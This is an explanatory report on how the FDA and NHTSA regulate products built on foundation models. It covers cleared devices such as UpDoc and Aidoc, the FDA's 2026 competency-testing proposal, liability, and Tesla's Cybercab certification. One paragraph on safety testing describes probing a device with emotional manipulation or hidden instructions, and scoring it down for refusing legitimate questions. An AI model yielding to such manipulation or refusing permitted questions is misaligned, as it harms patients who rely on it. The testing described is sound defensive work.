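Lack of access to the model's training data first causes trouble when the company tests its product. If the company uses a public set of medical questions, a high score would prove little, because the model may have seen the questions and answers during training and the company can't check. It can write new test cases that have never been online, which costs more but doesn't require the developer's help.

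The company is much better placed to provide test results. According to the FDA's 2026 paper, as Innolitics quotes it, the evaluation should cover the final device as configured for real use, "not the foundation model standing alone". Covington reads the paper the same way and concludes that the device manufacturer is responsible for the evaluation. The company has the prompt, the retrieval software and the hospital's instructions, so it can run thousands of simulated conversations before a patient uses the assistant.

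But the paper doesn't entirely exclude the model from the maker's work. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the FDA wants manufacturers to consider how to evaluate and monitor the device "and the underlying foundation model as applicable". The law firm Katten also expects that monitoring may have to include the model. A product maker can observe how the model behaves inside its own device but has little basis for explaining that behavior.

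The product maker also doesn't control some of that behavior. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the paper, the underlying model may determine what a device refuses to answer, which content policies apply and how it formats its output. For example, if the model's developer tightened its rules on discussing drugs, the assistant might refuse to repeat a dose that the hospital prescribed. Using a dated version of the model helps only until the developer retires that version. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the FDA has asked for advice on how manufacturers should detect such changes.

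The developer's incident logs may be the most valuable evidence the company can't get. If the model gives a dangerous reply once in every 50,000 conversations of a certain kind, an assistant that handles 2,000 such conversations a month would produce one about every two years, and the company might never recognize a pattern. A developer whose model serves hundreds of products could see many cases in a week, if it looks for them and its customers' privacy terms allow it. The company must report deaths and serious injuries involving its device to the FDA, but the developer generally has no such duty.

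The company can still validate the assistant for its intended use. The gaps in its evidence mainly limit what it can conclude about situations outside its tests. Knowing how a part was made often makes it possible to predict how the part will behave under new conditions, but the company lacks that knowledge about the model and has to rely on sampling. It would need to test a great many conversations to rule out a rare but lethal error.

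### What the developers' terms allow

Standard contract terms do little to close these gaps and may forbid the product altogether. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a license, including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A discharge assistant supervised by a nurse probably complies, but one that answers patients alone at night might not, depending on whether its answers count as tailored medical advice and how closely a nurse must be involved.

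Google Cloud's 2025 terms for its generative AI services were stricter. Customers could use the services for scheduling and other administrative tasks, but not for clinical purposes or in any way that required clearance or approval from a regulator. A company that obtained FDA clearance for a device built on hosted Gemini would therefore have breached its contract unless Google had agreed to different terms. Google also publishes medical models called MedGemma, which a device maker can download, run and freeze itself.

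Both companies' standard business terms from that period also disclaimed most warranties and generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. The terms gave ordinary customers no right to audit training records or read about other customers' incidents. OpenAI kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse, so a device maker that wanted a longer record for investigating complaints had to keep one itself.

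A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Hall Render advises device companies to look at audit rights, notice of updates, version control, incident response and plans for losing the service. These overlap heavily with what ISO 13485 expects from a supplier agreement, but a startup that signs up online with a credit card has little leverage to get them. Under the cap on liability, a company that spends $40,000 a year on model access could recover at most about that much from the developer, however badly the model's error injured a patient.

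### The Foundation Model Device Master File

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA suggested a way to get information from model developers without making them disclose it to their customers. A developer could submit a confidential file, which the FDA calls a Foundation Model Device Master File. If the developer gave permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application, and FDA reviewers could then read it. A company that offers other developers' models on its platform could also submit a file. Participation would be voluntary.

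The FDA's off-the-shelf software guidance has long suggested that vendors who want to keep their development and validation records from customers submit them to the agency in a master file. According to Innolitics, the minutes of a 2024 meeting with the FDA about a product built on a foundation model also pointed to the master file program. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2026), compared the mechanism to the FDA's arrangement for gel capsules in drugs. The capsule manufacturer may not want its customers to know the ingredients or the process, but the FDA needs both to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

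The FDA's list of possible contents, which Hall Render and Innolitics both summarize, includes:

- the model's architecture and the provenance of its training data
- uses that the developer supports, known limitations and the ways the model fails in health care
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments to notify customers of updates, and the availability of audit logs

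Much of this could come from the model card or system card that a developer already publishes, so a file might contain little new information. Its value would depend on confidential details, such as which medical sources were used in training or which errors kept appearing in internal tests.

The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, because the FDA doesn't approve master files but consults them when an application refers to one. Each device maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective, which makes sense because the same model could draft a simple reminder in one device and advise on insulin in another. A file could still spare several device makers from submitting the same description of the model, and help reviewers treat those makers consistently.

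A good master file for the discharge assistant would give FDA reviewers, but not the company, information about training data and known failures. If reviewers find a problem in a master file, they normally discuss the details with its owner and tell the applicant only that there is a deficiency. The FDA could therefore know more about the assistant's most important component than the company legally responsible for it. The company would still have to choose safeguards for failures it doesn't know about. A summary of hazards that the developer shares with its customers would help more with that than a secret file, and the developer could provide both.

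Developers also might not file at all. In its paper, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted by the consultancy Innolitics, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers could compete by filing, since device companies would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. That could persuade a developer that wants medical customers, but medical devices are a small market next to general office work and programming.

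Submitting a master file also has drawbacks for the developer. A developer that commits to giving notice of updates may have to release them more slowly. A list of supported medical uses might count as evidence that the developer intends its model for those uses, and intended medical use is what makes a product a device. The FDA could remove that worry by stating that it won't treat a master file as evidence of intended use.

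Compulsory disclosure would avoid the problem of incentives. A bill introduced in the U.S. House in March 2026 would direct a federal commission to require developers to submit information about their foundation models and publish some of it. The bill covers training data, testing and operation, before and after release. The FDA already has some leverage over applicants, at least in drug development. Covington (2025) notes that the agency has not ruled out requiring access, in some circumstances, to development data for AI models that drug companies use. But the article describes the developer as a third party to the dealings between the FDA and the drug company, and an applicant can't hand over data that the developer won't release.

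### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments on its paper until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The commenters disagreed widely.

Health systems and doctors mostly want validation to remain industry's job. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. In earlier consultations, MedTech Dive reported, hospitals had already called monitoring the manufacturer's job and noted that many hospitals lack the resources for it. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) wrote to another health agency that developers of commercial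 AI products must also be accountable for harms their products cause.

This is a reasonable answer to whether a hospital should validate the model. It is less helpful on how to split the work between the product maker and the model developer, because "developer" in these comments can mean either. If the small company behind the discharge assistant takes on all the validation, the hospital is formally better protected, but the company still can't see the model's training data.

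Device makers have tended to defend the rules they already follow. After the FDA's 2024 meeting on generative AI, AdvaMed, the main US trade association for medical technology, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient. The American College of Radiology thought the FDA needed to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a later consultation on monitoring AI devices, industry groups again pointed to existing controls under the quality system regulation (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Those controls include the supplier rules, which give the FDA authority over the device maker's purchasing, but AdvaMed's position would leave the component maker's exemption in place.

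Broader business groups also present model developers' views to regulators. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that its comments drew on feedback from foundation model providers, device manufacturers and health systems. It asked for tests of specific clinical tasks under defined conditions of use, and opposed judging a device on broad claims of "competency". That approach would keep evaluation at the level of the finished product, where the product maker carries it out. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which also represents developers of general-purpose models, urged the FDA in a letter on generative devices to check first whether existing oversight covers them and to avoid overly restrictive new requirements.

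The American Medical Association, in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, and the Connected Health Initiative, in a letter listed by Targeted News Service, both called for "risk-based" oversight. The Initiative also wanted it to be the "least burdensome". Almost anyone can support risk-based rules, and the phrase doesn't specify who must produce the evidence on a component's risks.

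### Who pays when the model causes harm

A patient or driver injured by a model can sue under state law, regardless of what regulators have done. Companies that sell defective products are often liable even if they took care, so the seller of the finished device or car is the obvious defendant. Whether the model developer is also liable depends largely on the component-parts doctrine. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective.

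Suppose the discharge assistant tells a patient with chest pain to rest. If the model has a strong general tendency to reassure people, the patient might argue that the model itself is defective. The developer would reply that it sold a general tool, warned against unsupervised medical use and did not write the prompt. This defense would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped fine-tune the assistant and had chosen its safeguards. The doctrine therefore gives a developer a legal reason to avoid the joint work that could make the product safer. Supplying a master file would probably not count as substantial participation by itself, but courts have not yet addressed the question.

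The patient also has to show that the thing that caused the harm is a product. Product liability law traditionally covers tangible goods, and courts have often excluded services and ideas. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating whether defendants would reoffend or miss court was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. A hosted model is commercial, but the customer never receives a copy.

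A federal judge in Florida took a more open view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let a component-parts claim proceed against Google, based on allegations that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so Garcia had not yet had to prove her allegations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test the judge's reasoning.

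The distinction between design and expression will be hard to apply to a medical assistant, because the text it generates may be what makes it dangerous. A missing alarm for chest pain looks like a design defect, while a single misleading answer looks more like expression, even though the company's choice of model and prompt made that answer likely.

Cars raise this problem less often, since their software comes as part of something everyone recognizes as a product. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver assistance system, and the verdict required Tesla to pay about $243 million. Because Tesla had made both the car and the software, the verdict offers little guidance on how a jury would divide blame between a carmaker and an outside supplier of a driving model.

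FDA review can also limit lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through premarket approval, the full review for the highest-risk class. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device with 510(k) clearance. Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) process, so their makers can generally still be sued.

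Congress has protected component suppliers before. In the early 1990s, DuPont and other companies stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants because lawsuits over the implants could cost far more than the sales brought in. In response, the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 shielded many suppliers of implant materials and parts. The act does not cover a model used in a discharge assistant, and model developers have so far relied on contracts to limit their liability. A liability cap does not bind an injured patient, who never signed the contract. But if the patient sues only the device company and wins, the cap can keep that company from recovering most of the money from the developer.

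## How the FDA tests a model-based device before sale

What a maker has to submit to the FDA before selling a device depends mainly on how risky the device is and whether a similar device is already on the market.

### The three routes to market

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already lawfully on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | Laboratory and software tests, sometimes clinical data |
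| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under rules written for the new type | Performance tests, often with a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III, the highest-risk class | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for this particular device | Usually clinical trials, plus a review of manufacturing |

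In a 510(k) submission, the maker compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, and shows that both have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the change must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show with data that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most 510(k) submissions include no clinical trial data.

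De Novo classification is for devices that have no predicate, meaning no similar device already on the market to compare them with. The FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, through this route in 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it usually sets special controls, such as required performance tests, for later devices of the same type. Those devices can then use the new device as their predicate.

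A 510(k) review concentrates on how a device differs from its predicate, so a company has a strong reason to limit the model's role until the product resembles an older device. A discharge assistant that answers any question a patient types would probably have no predicate, but the company might find one if the assistant only collected a few numbers and read out an instruction.

### UpDoc and the insulin calculator

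UpDoc V1.0 is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. The FDA received the submission (K253281) on September 29, 2025, and cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the app's maker announced the clearance in June 2026 and described it as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models.

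The predicate was the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator that patients operate with a keypad. The FDA classifies both products under a regulation titled "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which it also uses for drug dose calculators.

A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the target range for blood glucose, and what to do if a reading is too high or too low. The patient then reports readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. Software in the cloud computes the next dose from the clinician's settings, and the app relays it to the patient.

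FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes cloud software made up of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. It does not state which of them computes the dose, but it says any later modification must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* found the same division in a company patent, in which a language model conducts the conversation and fills in set fields while a clinical algorithm calculates the dose. The patent is only indirect evidence of what the company shipped, but it fits the FDA's description well.

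The design therefore keeps the language model from making the most dangerous decisions. No adjustment can change a dose by more than 20% unless the clinician sets another limit. The app records whether the patient has symptoms but does not interpret them. If the clinician's plan does not cover a symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

In its summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, the company wrote, "No clinical testing was performed." The company tested the software against the usual standards, tested its cybersecurity, and ran human factors studies in which patients and clinicians performed critical tasks with the product. The patients varied in how well they used technology and managed their diabetes. The public files do not include the number of participants or the errors they made.

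The two public documents also contain no figure for how often the Conversation Service records a patient's answer incorrectly. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the service enters 150, a calculator that works correctly will still compute the dose for 150 instead of 115. FDA reviewers may have seen error rates in the full submission. Neither public document uses the term "language model", which may explain why the Congressional Research Service found no authorized generative AI device in June 2026.

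### The trial behind UpDoc

The trade outlet HLTH (2026) reported that study evidence supported the device. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the probable source of that evidence, a small randomized trial at Stanford. The researchers assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to either usual care or a voice application on an Amazon smart speaker, and followed them for eight weeks. Each day, the application asked for the patient's glucose reading and recent insulin use, then gave an updated dose under a protocol that the patient's clinician had approved.

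Half of the patients using the application reached their optimal dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of those under usual care reached it in the full eight weeks. By the end, 81% of the application group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

But the trial tested different software. Nayak and colleagues describe their application as "rules based and deterministic", and they finished developing it in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Patients who used it averaged 7.3 dose adjustments, compared with 1.6 under usual care, and the researchers credit much of the benefit to these frequent adjustments. The trial is decent evidence that an approved protocol works better when software prompts the patient for a reading every day, but it provides no evidence about how a large language model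 would behave in that role.

The clearance is still easy to defend as a 510(k) because UpDoc's dosing logic resembles the predicate's, and the new conversational layer mostly moves information in and out. That layer is also the part the public has the least evidence about. A later company can now name UpDoc, including its voice and chat interface, as its own predicate.

### Aidoc and eleven findings on a scan

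On January 7, 2026, two weeks after clearing UpDoc, the FDA cleared software from the Israeli company Aidoc that uses a foundation model very differently. It examines CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis and alerts clinicians to suspected cases of eleven conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. Aidoc built the software on its own foundation model, CARE, so the model developer and the product maker are the same company (Aidoc, 2026). The algorithm is locked, meaning it does not change during use.

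This time the model makes the judgment itself, so the evidence is more detailed. In the summary that FDA (2026) published, Aidoc describes a study of 1,769 past scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each condition. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. Aidoc set its pass mark in advance and kept the test scans from the engineers who developed the algorithm. The software detected 94% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the condition, with the lowest rate for kidney stones that block urine and the highest for spleen injury. It correctly did not flag 95.7% to 99.3% of the scans without the condition in question.

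About half of the scans for each condition were positive, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If one scan in 100 showed a pelvic fracture, roughly four out of five fracture alerts would be false at the published rates. If false alarms for the eleven conditions were independent, about 24% of scans showing none of them would trigger at least one alert. These false alarms are tolerable because an alert only prompts a clinician to look at the full scan sooner, and the software does not move any other scan down the list. Aidoc also tested four other settings for each condition, each with a different balance between missed cases and false alarms.

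The predicate was an earlier Aidoc product for tears in the wall of the aorta, which Aidoc had also fine-tuned from a foundation model. The foundation model therefore counted as a similarity between the two devices, and its presence required no new route or new kind of test. In a letter dated March 26, 2026, the FDA cleared four more conditions on the same pattern. (Both Aidoc summaries conclude by describing the products as tools for incidental pulmonary embolism, which neither detects. It looks like text left over from another submission.)

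Aidoc could test its product this way because the software answers eleven yes-or-no questions, and a panel of radiologists can settle each one. This method will not work for the next products, which interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation to such tools from Aidoc and from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. A report can describe a fracture correctly but omit a nodule and have a misleading tone, and two good radiologists would write it differently.

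### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026 is mainly about such open-ended products. It is neither guidance nor policy, so a maker cannot rely on it and a reviewer cannot hold a maker to it. The FDA says on its web page for the paper that it does not intend to communicate even proposed expectations for the evidence in future submissions.

Covington says formal policy may be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from the agency's decisions on individual products. So for now, the UpDoc and Aidoc files are better evidence of what the agency accepts than the paper is.

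The FDA begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently a function acts:

- It gives information without steering the user, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs the user toward an action, such as going to the emergency department.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely by itself.

The other axis rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics, which gives the most detailed account of the paper, lists several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the device only supplies information. Among functions that act by themselves, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment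 for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how strongly an output directs the user by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general facts about heartburn can end with advice to stay home. Functions for patients may rank as riskier than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer.

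Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison exposes a weakness in the grid, which uses independence in place of probability even though a highly independent function can be wrong far less often than a supervised one. Covington makes the more practical criticism that the FDA does not specify what evidence each region would require or how the regions correspond to Classes I, II and III.

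UpDoc reached the market without a clinical test, even though advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin is another of the FDA's high-risk examples. The classification and the lack of a test are compatible if the high-risk function is the dose calculator and the generative function only collects data. A product's place on the grid would then depend on how its maker divides it into functions, and the FDA would have to decide whether those functions are actually separate.

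### Testing competency

The FDA's central idea for testing before sale is to assess a device's competency, roughly as medicine assesses doctors, who are not examined on every possible case. *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (Axios, 2026) first reported the plan. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency's reason is that people can ask a generative device so many things, and it can answer in so many ways, that the traditional method of testing a representative sample may not be feasible.

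In the examination stage, called benchmarking, the maker would run many test cases through the finished device, without patients, and score the answers. The FDA lists ten elements, and each maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The elements cover safety behavior, clinical skill, consistency across patients and wordings, and, for devices that carry out multi-step tasks, the ability to plan and to detect when a tool has failed.

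The tests of safety behavior are the most demanding. A tester might describe chest pain that worsens over several messages, measure how long the device takes to recommend emergency care, and check whether a hopeful patient can persuade it to offer reassurance instead. A device that sends everyone to the emergency department would also fail. Other tests would use emotional manipulation or hidden instructions to try to push the device beyond its intended use. It would also score lower if it refused legitimate questions to stay within that use.

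Hall Render reports that makers would set the test methods, scoring rules, expert graders and pass marks before testing. The graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Innolitics reads the paper as allowing another language model to do the grading, but the same expectation of independence applies. A model may have seen a public benchmark during training, and the FDA warns that such benchmarks may also have become too easy or may not represent real patients.

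Because a device can pass an examination and still fail in a clinic, the FDA describes a second stage, clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, in increasing order of rigor and exposure of patients:

- retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on records of real past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but clinicians do not see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
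- clinicians' judgments of the device's work on real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial

Not every device would need a prospective study. For answers with no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that, depending on the intended use, the right comparison may be between a clinician using the device and the device alone. Comparison with a median clinician is a reasonable way to judge overall quality but a poor way to detect rare, disastrous errors. A device can match a doctor's average score while making errors that no doctor would make, and it will repeat them in every hospital that uses it.

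Lenz thinks benchmarking and confirmation are verification and validation under new names. That is largely fair, so the FDA could probably ask for most of these tests under its current powers.

In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred tests of specific clinical tasks to this broader assessment of competency. A separate objection is that assessing competency amounts to licensing medical practice. Narrow tests give more reliable results because the maker can define the population of cases and sample from it. Broad tests are more likely to reveal what happens when a patient asks a discharge assistant about a relative's pills. The FDA also ties its tests to intended use, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. But patients can ask a general-purpose model such questions whatever its label says, so a maker who tests only the labeled task misses some of the ways patients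 will use it.

### How many clean cases are enough

Neither side's preference determines how many cases a maker has to test. Lenz identifies sample size as the main difficulty, and the FDA has asked for advice on it. For serious errors, the number of cases needed is easy to calculate but discouragingly large.

Suppose a device makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. The probability of seeing no serious error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a test finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

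| Independent cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% (exact value) |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The top row shows the Stanford trial, in which 16 patients used the voice application without a severe episode of low blood sugar. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17% over eight weeks. A respectably sized clinical study that found no serious errors in 300 cases still couldn't rule out a rate of one patient in 100. No company is likely to run a prospective study of 30,000 patients for a discharge assistant, so evidence about rare errors has to come from benchmarking or from use after sale.

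Simulated conversations take much longer to grade than to produce. At five minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take a clinician 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A language model could grade them overnight, but its mistakes would weaken the result. If it overlooked half of the serious errors, finding none in 30,000 cases would support an upper bound of only 1 in 5,000 on the rate of serious errors. With one confirmed error, the maker would need about 47,000 cases in total, instead of 30,000, to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

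The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent. A test team that writes 100 scenarios and has a computer reword each of them 300 times has 30,000 conversations. But if the device's mistakes depend more on the medical situation than on the wording, the team has something closer to 100 independent cases and a bound near 3%. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the device will handle in use. Tests built to trick the device are good for finding faults, but their failure rate can't be taken as the rate among ordinary patients.

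UpDoc's design looks sensible because its dosing rule is fixed. Engineers can examine the rule and prove, for example, that it never exceeds the clinician's maximum dose, without having to infer this from 30,000 conversations.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterward

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it more closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

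Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. A study before sale tests one version of the device on one group of patients, months before launch, and may cost more than a small company has. Monitoring after sale covers the patients who actually use the device and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultant who wrote the paper urged the FDA to make this trade in 2024 and sells services to the companies that would benefit. The argument about rare errors is still sound, because a device in wide use will reach 30,000 cases long before any trial does.

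However, monitoring finds only what someone recognizes as an error. If a discharge assistant handles 2,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous reply in one out of 10,000, it will give one about every five months. Clinicians who review a random 1% of the conversations will read 20 a month and can expect to see a dangerous reply about once in 42 years. Random review works for common faults, but to find rare ones, a maker would do better to examine every conversation that mentions chest pain or follow up with patients who return to the hospital.

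Patients also face this uncertainty in the meantime, perhaps without knowing it. Researchers running a trial tell participants that the product is experimental and have rules for stopping early. Ordinary customers of a cleared device have neither protection unless the FDA requires disclosure and a stopping rule.

Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance on De Novo and premarket approval allows evidence gathered after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. She adds that the FDA may need new legal authority to impose the monitoring requirements. Makers would also need hospitals' help with monitoring, because hospitals hold data that makers cannot collect alone, such as whether a patient came back two days later. Many hospitals lack the resources to help.

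### The TEMPO pilot

On December 5, 2025, the FDA announced a small, voluntary pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). According to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*, the pilot allows the use of digital devices without premarket authorization in care that Medicare pays for through ACCESS, a payment model for chronic conditions. The FDA then reviews data from their real-world use. Medical Device Network reported that the pilot would start in January 2026 and include devices for managing cardiometabolic conditions.

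Some participants use generative AI. MedTech Dive names Limbic, whose product provides cognitive behavioral therapy. It says the companies are exempt from premarket authorization requirements while they collect data. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes Limbic's product as a language model with checks on its inputs and outputs and alerts to clinicians.

The FDA describes TEMPO as a "risk-based enforcement approach", which is more accurate than calling it early approval. The agency has chosen not to enforce the requirement to show that these devices are safe and effective before patients use them, and has not itself found that they are. It applies the same enforcement discretion to some low-risk software, but TEMPO adds data collection. A selected company still needs authorization to sell its device outside the pilot if the device falls under the premarket requirements.

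The pilot should show fairly well whether patients' blood pressure falls or their depression improves, because those outcomes are common enough to measure in a modest group. It will show much less about rare harm. If 1,000 patients used a therapy product and none was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

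## How NHTSA oversees vehicle software without approving it first

Manufacturers normally sell cars without NHTSA reviewing them first. They certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterward if something seems wrong. The FDA's TEMPO pilot similarly lets a few device makers reach patients before the agency has reviewed their evidence.

A manufacturer has to recall and fix vehicles that fail to meet a standard or have a safety defect. A vehicle can have a defect even if it meets every standard. Because no standard yet covers how software drives, NHTSA has to treat bad driving by software as a defect, which it can do only after someone notices the problem.

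### What a standard can require

Under 49 U.S.C. 30111, a safety standard must meet the need for motor vehicle safety, be practicable, and state its requirements in objective terms. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the test procedures must also be objective and must allow a manufacturer to make sure that its vehicle will pass.

Courts have enforced both conditions. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court held that an objective test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions and relies on instrument readings rather than opinion. The court sent back a rule on airbags and similar restraints because the rule described the crash-test dummy too loosely. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), another appeals court suspended parts of a truck brake standard as impracticable because the antilock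 systems needed to meet it were too unreliable on the road.

Self-certification depends on these conditions because a company needs to know whether its cars comply before it signs a legal declaration that they do. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg News that a manufacturer should be able to know this "with certainty" (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026).

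Brakes suit such a test. A driver brings the car to a set speed on a surface with known friction, applies the brakes and measures the stopping distance, and a second laboratory should get the same figure. Some automated behavior can be tested this way too. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is a single response with a clear result. Under the standard NHTSA issued for it in 2024, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour.

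Driving as a whole requires many judgments, often several at once. Nobody can read a learned system's rules from its weights, so the author of a standard can't list the situations in which it behaves differently and write a test for each. A car that stops for a dummy crossing from the right at noon may still miss a child in a costume at dusk. The manufacturer can also train the system on the published test until the car passes. NHTSA could make that harder by specifying a wide range of speeds, angles and lighting and testing at random points within it. But then every car would have to pass at every point, and a company can rarely be certain of that when it knows its software's reliability only from samples.

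So far NHTSA has mainly adapted old standards, such as those on wipers and defrosters, to cars without drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a hand or foot brake control while keeping the stopping distances. Covington (2026) reports that NHTSA called whether the software brakes at the right moment "an independent question" about the automated driving system. No existing federal standard covers that question, so a car could meet all of them and still run red lights.

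In its March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA described some of its research on methods for testing driving. The research covers independent trip recorders, objective ways to choose test scenarios, and augmented reality that mixes virtual objects with real ones on a test track.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had notified NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards. The day service began, the agency opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to such a car.

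A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned the brake standard, which still requires a foot control. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla declared the entire file confidential in the public version of its answer, so NHTSA can read it but the public can't.

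Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicles also lack manual controls, applied instead for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA had to publish the application, take comments and decide whether the exemption served the public interest. It approved limited commercial service in July 2026, ten months after Zoox applied. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that Tesla used the normal process, which is self-certification. The dispute is over whether a manufacturer can self-certify a car that lacks the controls the standards specify.

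An exemption is the closest thing US vehicle law has to FDA premarket review, but a manufacturer needs one when its vehicle lacks required hardware. A robotaxi with an unused steering wheel and pedals can meet the standards as written without an exemption, even if its software drives worse than Zoox's.

### What crash reports can show

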